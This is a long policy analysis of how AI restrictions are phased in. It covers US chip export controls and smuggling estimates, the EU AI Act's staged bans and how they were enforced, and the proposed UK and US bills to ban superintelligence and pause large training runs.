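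Compute and capability thresholds work best together. A compute threshold can determine which developers must report a training run in advance and let officials test the model during training. A capability threshold can then determine what those developers must stop. This approach would miss a small, efficient model that never reaches the compute threshold, which is another reason to keep lowering that threshold.

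### American controls on chip exports

The United States already restricts the supply of AI chips, mainly to keep China behind rather than to prevent dangerous AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, which have changed direction several times.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Controls cover more chips |
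| December 2024 | Further limits on chips and equipment |
| January 2025 | New checks for chip factories, and licences for chips almost worldwide (the AI Diffusion Rule) |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | The bureau says that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government lifts the H20 restriction, but China then limits imports |
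| January 2026 | The more powerful H200 becomes eligible for sale to China |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies |

The early steps appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

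The AI Diffusion Rule was a staged restriction that ended before its main steps began. The outgoing Biden administration announced it in January 2025, with exemptions for certain allies and for small orders, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of advanced models' weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

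Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and formally repealed it 18 months later. The control on weights ended with the rule. The notice period gave companies time to prepare, but it also let a new government drop the rule before anyone depended on it.

The H200 decision loosened the controls again. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application to sell these chips to China instead of normally refusing it. Companies may ship at most half as many of a chip to China as to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped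 sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company would restart H200 production for Chinese customers, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

### How many chips smugglers get through

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips that left lawful supply chains. The chips in these sources add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning they have the same computing power as that many H100s. Epoch then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases.

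The estimated total depends most on how much of this smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that outsiders detect about 25% of it, but the true share could be from 10% to 80%. For every 100,000 chips in proven cases, the total would be 125,000 if outsiders detect 80% and a million if they detect 10%.

The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gives a middle estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second about 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

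Earlier estimates are similar but not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's dealer method and an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the newsletter ChinaTalk both borrow from that work, so a shared mistake about the dealers would affect all three estimates.

Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but Epoch considers a gap this large consistent with large-scale smuggling.

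Leakage seems to increase when controls are stricter. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when even the weaker H20 chip was restricted.

The profits help explain why. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. If a smuggler pays $100 for chips that sell for $150 and has a 25% chance of being caught, smuggling is profitable on average unless being caught costs more than $150. Losing the chips accounts for $100 of that, so the penalty has to exceed $50 to make smuggling unprofitable. If the chips sell for double their original price, the penalty has to exceed $200.

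### Who enforces the controls

The bureau's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for 2026, with 25 officials overseas. The bureau's head told Congress in July that these resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). One indictment alleges that staff at the American company Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, about 20 times the unit's annual budget. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a time when one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

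The administration wants to raise the enforcement unit's budget to $301 million and its staff to 669 positions, with 65 officials overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security as a whole requested $303 million in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Congress gave it $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, even without the extra staff. A few very large cases can produce most of such a total, so the increase does not show that smugglers are much more likely to be caught.

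Diplomacy can also delay enforcement. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Two years later, the government had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

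### From selling chips to renting them out

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully get around the controls by renting computers in other countries. Such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures quoted in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

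A rule that took effect on 19 November closes part of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 H100s. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings. With some exceptions, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

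The new rule restricts use as well as supply, because it also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Use is harder to police than supply, because customs officers can't tell who is using a computer in Malaysia by inspecting shipments.

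The controls have probably limited China's computing power despite the smuggling. According to Epoch, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the United States might have led even without the controls, and China's best models are still only months behind despite the large US advantage in chips.

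### Can companies stop on their own?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both paused some of their training in 2026. A company can evidently stop training when it wants to, since it controls its own computers and needs no one's permission. But it might not stop for long if a rival were about to overtake it.

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it later removed that pledge. It paused some work anyway, so a company may still pause without having promised to. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can drop when it chooses. A legal ban would bind all the companies at once, so each would lose less by stopping.

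Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has paused training. A company that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, so its electricity use may hardly change. A late product might indicate a pause or an ordinary delay. Inspectors would need the company's records of what its chips were doing, or measurements from inside the data centre.

Keep the Future Human suggests building chips that produce cryptographic proof of how much computing a training run used. This could confirm a company's claims about a declared run. Ruling out secret runs would require covering every large group of chips, including smuggled ones. Employees may provide evidence more quickly. Under Britain's 1811 law, sailors who informed on slave traders escaped punishment, and an AI law could protect and reward staff who report violations of a pause.

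### Would the work move abroad?

After China banned bitcoin mining, many miners moved to other countries, and AI developers might do the same. Those that stay might fall behind foreign rivals. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took the progress of Chinese models as proof that the United States must not slow itself down with excessive regulation.

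This is a strong objection to a ban on training in one country. Keep the Future Human accepts that developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving, so it calls for an agreement that includes both the United States and China.

The objection is weaker against limits on chips. A developer can move its staff and model weights within days, but it still needs somewhere with enough chips and power. A few countries control the supply of chips and the machines that make them. Those countries could refuse to supply any country that welcomes banned work. Rivals also learn from the leaders' published research and models, so a halt by the leaders would probably slow the others somewhat. However, China already has capable models and a growing chip industry, so controls without its agreement would only delay the work.

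### Would it resume faster after a pause?

Progress might also jump when a pause ends, because chips and better methods would have accumulated during it. The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. The figures below assume a two-year pause, with computing power growing 2.5-fold a year if chip sales continue and shrinking by 20% a year if they stop.

| What stops for two years | Computing power | Efficiency | Possible jump |
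|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6.3 times | 9 times | 56-fold |
| Training runs and chip sales | 0.64 times | 9 times | 5.8-fold |
| The same, with research slowed to 1.5-fold a year | 0.64 times | 2.3 times | 1.4-fold |

A pause on training alone could thus allow a very large jump. This would not necessarily be worse than having no pause, because developers would probably have reached the same point by the same date anyway. The main loss would be the intermediate models, which would have let researchers find problems while the systems were weaker.

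Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip sales during the pause and raising the training limit in small steps afterwards, with tests at each step. Companies would press governments to raise the limit quickly, because billions of dollars' worth of chips would be partly idle.

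## The EU AI Act's bans, which applied before their penalties

The European Union has been banning certain AI practices in stages since February 2025, while a legal pause on AI training is still a proposal. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a short list of practices and sets rules for many other kinds of AI. The first bans began to apply six months before any authority could fine a company for breaking them.

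### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it did not apply until two years later. Article 113 sets separate dates for some chapters, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of them. The current dates are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and the original ones are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

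| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans, the duty to name national authorities, and duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers, and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
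| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into other products (originally 2 August 2027) |

General-purpose models are the versatile models behind tools such as chatbots. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are lawful but could harm people's health, safety or rights.

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. Companies had some warning because negotiators had agreed on the delay on 7 May. The Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the delay to help businesses, according to *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times.

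### Which acts Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the Act contains the bans. The first group includes bans on social scoring, some manipulative AI and some uses of facial recognition. Employers also may not use AI to track their staff's emotions, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* explains.

*Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists three acts that most of the bans cover: placing a system on the market (making it available in the EU for the first time), putting it into service (supplying it for first use or starting to use it oneself), and using it. Article 5 therefore bans both supply and use, and both bans started on the same day.

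Article 5 does not forbid possession, so a company that stops using a banned system may keep its copy. The Act also exempts scientific research and military and national security work. The Commission wants authorities to read these exemptions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Act would let a laboratory build a system that nobody may sell or use in the EU.

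The Act is less clear about whom the bans bind. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5 lists acts without limiting them to "providers" and "deployers", the Act's terms for the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. The Commission's guidelines mostly discuss those two groups. A web host or payment company that serves a banned product probably commits none of the three acts.

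### Six months without fines

The Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 179*, acknowledges that the bans would have their "full effect" only once governance and enforcement were in place. It explains that they applied early because the banned practices posed an unacceptable risk and because the bans could affect other legal procedures.

Companies had little official guidance when the bans started. Two days later, on 4 February 2025, the Commission approved a draft of its non-binding guidelines. They would not apply until the Commission formally adopted them in every EU language, according to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The translations were available from 29 July, four days before the penalties started.

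The law firm Paul, Weiss told businesses in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, its summary of the guidelines, that people affected by a banned practice could go to national courts even before the penalties applied, for example to seek an injunction ordering a company to stop. But the Act gave them no express right to damages.

Private lawsuits were a weak substitute for a regulator. An employee would first have to discover that software was tracking her emotions, then pay a lawyer, and might win only an order to switch it off. By contrast, the British and American slave trade laws of 1807 gave informers half the fine. It is unclear whether anyone sued, since a local injunction might have gone unnoticed.

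Some companies may have thought fines had already started. In February 2025, a CNBC story, republished by NBC Los Angeles as *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*, said they could face penalties. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* correctly reported that member states had until August to name a regulator.

Once the penalties applied, the maximum fine was €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million.

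### Did the gap really end in August 2025?

Authorities need powers to investigate as well as to fine. The law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that the Act's market surveillance rules, which include the powers to investigate, would not apply until 2 August 2026. It thought regulators probably could not impose penalties before then either. On this reading, the enforcement gap lasted 18 months instead of six.

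Other experts disagree. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025. Simmons & Simmons has a good argument, though, because Article 113 makes the chapter on penalties apply early but not the one on market surveillance.

The dispute mattered less in practice because many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the bans in June 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

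At least four of the 27 member states, and probably more, missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so in December 2026, and appointments in eleven countries were only temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Koever (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that Germany's regulator took on the role only in the summer of 2026.

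Belgium was delayed because its government wanted several regulators to share the work, which required a more complicated law to appoint them. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* reports that the government had set aside money for the main regulator, but parliament had not set a date to vote on the law.

About a year after the first bans started, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action over a prohibited practice. No fine or order under Article 5 seems to have become public by early December 2026.

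### A year of duties without powers

The gap between rules and penalties was longer for general-purpose models. From August 2025, providers had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, defined partly by training compute, also had to address large-scale risks. But the Commission could not investigate or fine providers for another year (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

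The Commission did not yet have these powers in the spring of 2026, when its officials met Anthropic several times about the company's Mythos model. Anthropic had restricted the model's release because it might help hackers. By early May, the Commission still had no access to the model. A spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

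The Commission used the powers within a month. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, the office asked developers about safety and security. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had neither published their training data summaries nor taken part in informal talks.

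This suggests that many companies ignored a duty while nobody could punish them for it. But some may not have been late, because the Act gave providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Many of the largest developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, cooperated early by signing the voluntary code that shows how to meet the duties, though Meta refused.

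### The new bans of December 2026

The new bans grew out of a scandal over Grok, the social network X's chatbot. In late December 2025, X added picture editing to Grok, and users made huge numbers of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how officials opened investigations under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and under data protection law.

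The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amending law did not include such a ban. The member states added one in March 2026, and Parliament adopted a similar position, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Adding to an existing list of banned practices may have saved time, since the ban started only about eleven months after the scandal.

Both new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms. They cover AI systems that generate:

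- realistic images or recordings of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual acts without that person's explicit consent
- child sexual abuse material, with very narrow exceptions for bodies such as the police.

The bans cover the same three acts as the earlier ones, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They also apply to general chatbots and image generators that people can use for this purpose, unless the provider has built in adequate safeguards. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that this was "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on a system's purpose and use.

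According to Koever, the law makes anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This keeps the original developer from being liable for every misuse, but the person who made the change may be anonymous.

This time the penalties were in place from the first day. People could complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the guidelines were late again. The Commission published only a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

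The Commission also used the Digital Services Act, which it could already enforce. On 2 December it sent questions about nudification apps, which make pictures of clothed people look nude, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. This puts pressure on the large companies that help people find the apps, much as Britain's ban on insuring slave voyages put pressure on insurers.

Many of the banned services are harder for regulators to reach. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible that day. The authorities had barely had time to act, but the sites' operators had known the date for over four months. A large fine does little to deter an operator abroad who doesn't expect to pay it.

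Agora's researchers had warned about this in October. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images live on the sites. Most of the rest appeared in search records or on pages that linked their names to a nudification tool. The team wants app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have their own duties.

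### Did the early bans work?

Supporters of an early ban can argue that it gives companies time to adjust and establishes that a practice is unacceptable. Law professor Philipp Hacker expects the new bans to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This is plausible, since earlier supply bans also worked best against visible suppliers.

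If a company withdrew or changed a product during the six months without fines, that would be good evidence for this view. It is unclear whether any provider did so because of the 2025 bans, and companies have little reason to announce that they have dropped a feature. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of real people, but they may do this more out of ordinary caution than because of the Act, and users can get around the blocks.

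The record suggests that the 2025 bans were untested. The lack of fines could mean that companies obeyed or that nobody was checking. Some practices, such as social scoring by private companies, may already have been rare in Europe. Without figures from before and after February 2025, nobody can say how much difference the bans made.

The new bans should be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a website still works. If Agora repeats its count in mid-2027 and finds most of the sites gone, that would suggest the bans had an effect. The researchers would also need to look for replacement sites and test whether the old ones had only blocked European visitors, who can get around such blocks by disguising their location.

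## The British and American bills to ban superintelligence

Unlike the EU's first bans, which covered practices that companies could already sell, the British and American bills would ban superintelligence, which as far as anyone knows does not exist yet. There are therefore no owners to exempt or compensate. Work that might lead to superintelligence is harder to restrict, because much of it is also ordinary AI development. Both bills would restrict that work in stages.

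Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in places from the bill Sobel introduced. The differences are probably small, because the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), matches the draft almost word for word.

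Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. In between, they seem to have narrowed its definition of superintelligence. Their first summary covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A system that only matches human performance would probably no longer meet this part of the definition. The other part still covers any system that could destroy or disempower humanity.

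### Which acts the bills cover

The American column below relies partly on the list of banned acts in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

| Act | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence | Banned | Banned |
| Deploying it | Banned | Banned |
| Operating it | Banned | Not listed separately |
| Acquiring or distributing it | Not listed | Banned |
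| Keeping it | Not listed | Not listed |
| Developing weaker but advanced AI | Limits on dangerous skills and automated research | Pause from 10²⁵ operations upwards |

Neither bill clearly bans possession. The American bill's ban on acquiring a superintelligence would apply to someone who buys or steals one, but perhaps not to a company that already had one when the law took effect. The new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so an owner the department knew about probably could not keep it for long.

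Under the British bill, a court that convicts someone of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence must order the forfeiture of the relevant weights, data and hardware, and then have them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence. The draft does not list merely storing the weights as an offence. It also does not define "deploying", so a court would have to decide whether selling or publishing the weights counts.

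Both gaps would be easy to close now. Banning possession of guns was expensive because thousands of people already owned them, but a ban on possessing superintelligence would take nothing from anyone if it started before the first one existed. It would also give the police a reason to act against someone who held a copy but had not yet run it.

### The British order of steps

The British draft would come into force three months after royal assent. It would then be a crime to work intentionally on developing a superintelligence, to carry on work with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one, or to intentionally deploy or operate one. The offences would apply to the government as well as companies.

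Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a further daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover if they carry on. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million a day. It would be no defence that a company hoped to produce benefits or followed its own safety policy.

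The draft also restricts precursors:

- **Compute.** The Home Secretary could require major suppliers of AI computing power to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, where known, why. Any supplier would have to report suspected illegal use.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making their models much better at hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, or developing weapons and other dangerous technology. The draft counts a skill only if the model can use it without meaningful human direction.
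- **Automated AI research.** The draft bans work aimed at getting AI systems to do a large part of AI research on their own. The maximum sentence is again life.

None of these restrictions would have any effect until the Home Secretary makes regulations. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list compute, the four skills and automated research in regulations, but sets no deadline.

| Time after royal assent | What starts under the British draft |
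|---|---|
| 3 months | Offences of developing, deploying and operating superintelligence; inspections where officials suspect an offence; orders to suspend work |
| Within 6 months | Rules on self-reporting and whistle-blowing; government emergency plans |
| No deadline | Monitoring of compute; precautions against dangerous skills; the ban on automated AI research |

The lack of a deadline also weakens the emergency powers. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. But this power would apply only when a skill listed in the regulations approached a dangerous level, so the Home Secretary could not use it until that list existed.

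The rules on precautions could take longest. Before making them, the Home Secretary must give Parliament an assessment covering the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the rules go no further than necessary. This is a sensible safeguard against overreach, but it gives a reluctant government an easy reason to delay. The draft also leaves the fine for ignoring the precautions to be set by regulations. Its penalty clause mistakenly cites a subsection that creates no offence, which Parliament would need to correct.

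Another problem is that the main offences could take effect up to three months before the rules that protect people who report accidents. Suppose an engineer discovers in month four that a test model has become far better at hacking than intended. Existing employment law gives whistle-blowers some protection against dismissal, but reporting the result could expose the engineer to prosecution. Britain's slave trade law of 1811 handled this better by including both the prison sentences and a way for informers to escape them in the same Act.

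Ministers could avoid much of the delay. British law generally lets them make regulations after an Act has passed but before it takes effect, if the Act needs them to work. A willing Home Secretary could therefore have the precursor lists and the reporting rules ready at three months. Parliament could also require this by having the offences and the reporting rules take effect on the same day.

### Who would enforce the British ban

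The Home Secretary would enforce the ban. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test a model without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could also order a company to preserve evidence or suspend work, and anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for up to two years.

The draft allows the Home Secretary to pass enforcement to another public authority but does not require it. This avoids the delay the EU had when member states were slow to name their regulators, but the draft doesn't provide inspectors who can judge whether a training run is dangerous. The AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, so it is the obvious place to find them.

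The British bill would apply only to work with a substantial part of its technical, computing or organisational steps in the United Kingdom, so a company that worked entirely abroad would commit no offence. A London company that rented computers in America might still be covered, because its managers and researchers would be doing much of the work in Britain.

### The American order of steps

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the American pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold to help identify the most advanced general-purpose models. The permanent ban on superintelligence would presumably start the same day as the pause, since federal laws normally take effect on enactment unless they set another date.

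As Stan describes it, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had issued its rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter, a kind of licence from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

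The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous abilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. As written, this ban would apply sooner than the British draft's ban on automated AI research, which starts only after the Home Secretary makes regulations.

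Even a cooperative government would need time to end the pause. The US Department of Education opened six to seven months after Congress created it in 1979, and mostly took over existing offices. An AI department would have far fewer offices to take over. Federal agencies also normally consult the public before making rules, which often takes more than a year. A pause of one to two years therefore seems likely even if nobody tries to prolong it.

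### Who could prosecute before the department exists?

The Justice Department could probably bring charges from the first day, unless the bill's text gives that job only to the new department. Its lawyers normally prosecute federal crimes, and the FBI can investigate them without waiting for a specialist regulator. The bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years, which according to Tom's Guide would apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law.

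Other parts of the bill would have to wait for the new department, which would issue the charters and inspect models before release. It could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. The sponsors threaten companies with "the corporate death penalty", meaning that they would lose permission to operate, but this penalty could not apply until the department had issued charters.

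Detection is the larger gap. A prosecutor would need to learn that a company was training a model above the limit, and no specialist agency would be checking training runs until the department opened. Large developers would probably comply anyway, because their executives would risk prison and thousands of employees could report violations. Secret runs by smaller groups would be harder to find.

The Justice Department also answers to the president. Donald Trump opposes the kind of restrictions in the bill, so his administration might make little effort to enforce them. Brazil's ban on importing enslaved people had little effect when the authorities chose not to enforce it.

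### A training run caught half-way

Suppose a company is training a model on about 11,600 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the chips perform about 4 × 10²³ operations a day, so the full 100-day run will take 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A new law takes effect on day 50, when the company has used 2 × 10²⁵.

Under the American bill, the company would have to stop that day, because it has already passed the limit and the sponsors describe no exemption for runs in progress. It could presumably keep the half-trained weights and resume once the pause ends and it has a charter. If the chips cost $2 an hour each to rent, leaving them idle would cost about $560,000 a day. The company could reduce this loss by using the chips to run its existing models for customers.

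A rival on day 20 of an identical run would have used only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the law counts operations already performed, the rival could train for almost five more days and stop just below the limit. If the law counts the planned total, the rival would have to stop at once. Congress should specify in the bill which count applies, because a developer could otherwise plan its runs to finish just under the limit.

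Suppose the first company is in London and the British Act comes into force on day 50. The company has had three months' notice since royal assent, and may have started the run in that time. It could probably continue the run, because the draft has no compute limit. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended to develop a superintelligence, or that it recklessly ignored a substantial risk of doing so. Training a better chatbot would not normally be enough to prove either.

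Once the regulations listed the dangerous skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk if the half-trained model turned out to be much better at hacking. If the company had also skipped a required precaution connected with that risk, this would be enough to prove recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary. Each further day of training would count as a new offence.

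Training a model before the Act took effect would not be a crime, but the company would need to review the model before continuing to train it. If the company was using AI agents to design and run the training with little human approval, it would also have to stop doing so once the regulations banned automated research.

The British draft follows the danger more closely, but the American bill is easier to apply because a company can count the operations used in training more reliably than it can predict what a half-trained model will be able to do. However, the American limit would have to be lowered regularly as training becomes more efficient.

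### The data-centre moratorium

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders proposed a supply ban on AI computing capacity. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4214, would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including half-built ones, from the day it became law. Existing data centres could keep running, so a company could still train a large model in one.

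The definition covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that use liquid cooling. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them. Together they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks, so even a site just above 20 megawatts could train a model big enough to fall under Sanders' later bill.

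The moratorium would end only when Congress passed another law that expressly ended it. The bill lists what Congress would first have to put in place:

- federal approval of AI products before release
- policies to prevent job losses from AI and share its wealth with the public
- protection against higher electricity bills and environmental harm
- a right for affected communities to reject a data centre
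- an end to government subsidies, and union jobs at the sites.

These conditions cover much more than AI safety, and Congress could take years to agree on all of them. A later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. But the president could not end the moratorium alone by issuing weak rules, so it would be harder to undo than the pause in the superintelligence bill.

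An existing agency would check compliance. The energy secretary could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term for building illegally, so the government would probably have to ask a court to stop the work. A court order may be enough, since nobody can build a large data centre in secret and a half-finished building is of little use.

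The bill is also meant to stop the work from moving abroad. The commerce secretary would have to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so this could amount to a near-total ban on American exports of AI hardware. It would go much further than the present controls on sales to China and would affect allies too.

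LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) showed no co-sponsors for the bill and no progress since the day Sanders introduced it, when the Senate referred it to a committee. The superintelligence bill has at least one sponsor in each chamber. The two bills would complement each other, because chips could still accumulate under a pause on training alone, and companies could keep training on the chips they have if only construction were halted.

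### Are the definitions too vague?

Vague definitions matter more in these bills than in the XL Bully ban, where owners could at least measure their dogs. Suppose a system outperforms the average adult at 80 out of 100 tasks but experts at only 40. Whether it exceeds human performance in most domains depends on which people the law uses for comparison and who chose the tasks. The sponsors' summaries don't specify either.

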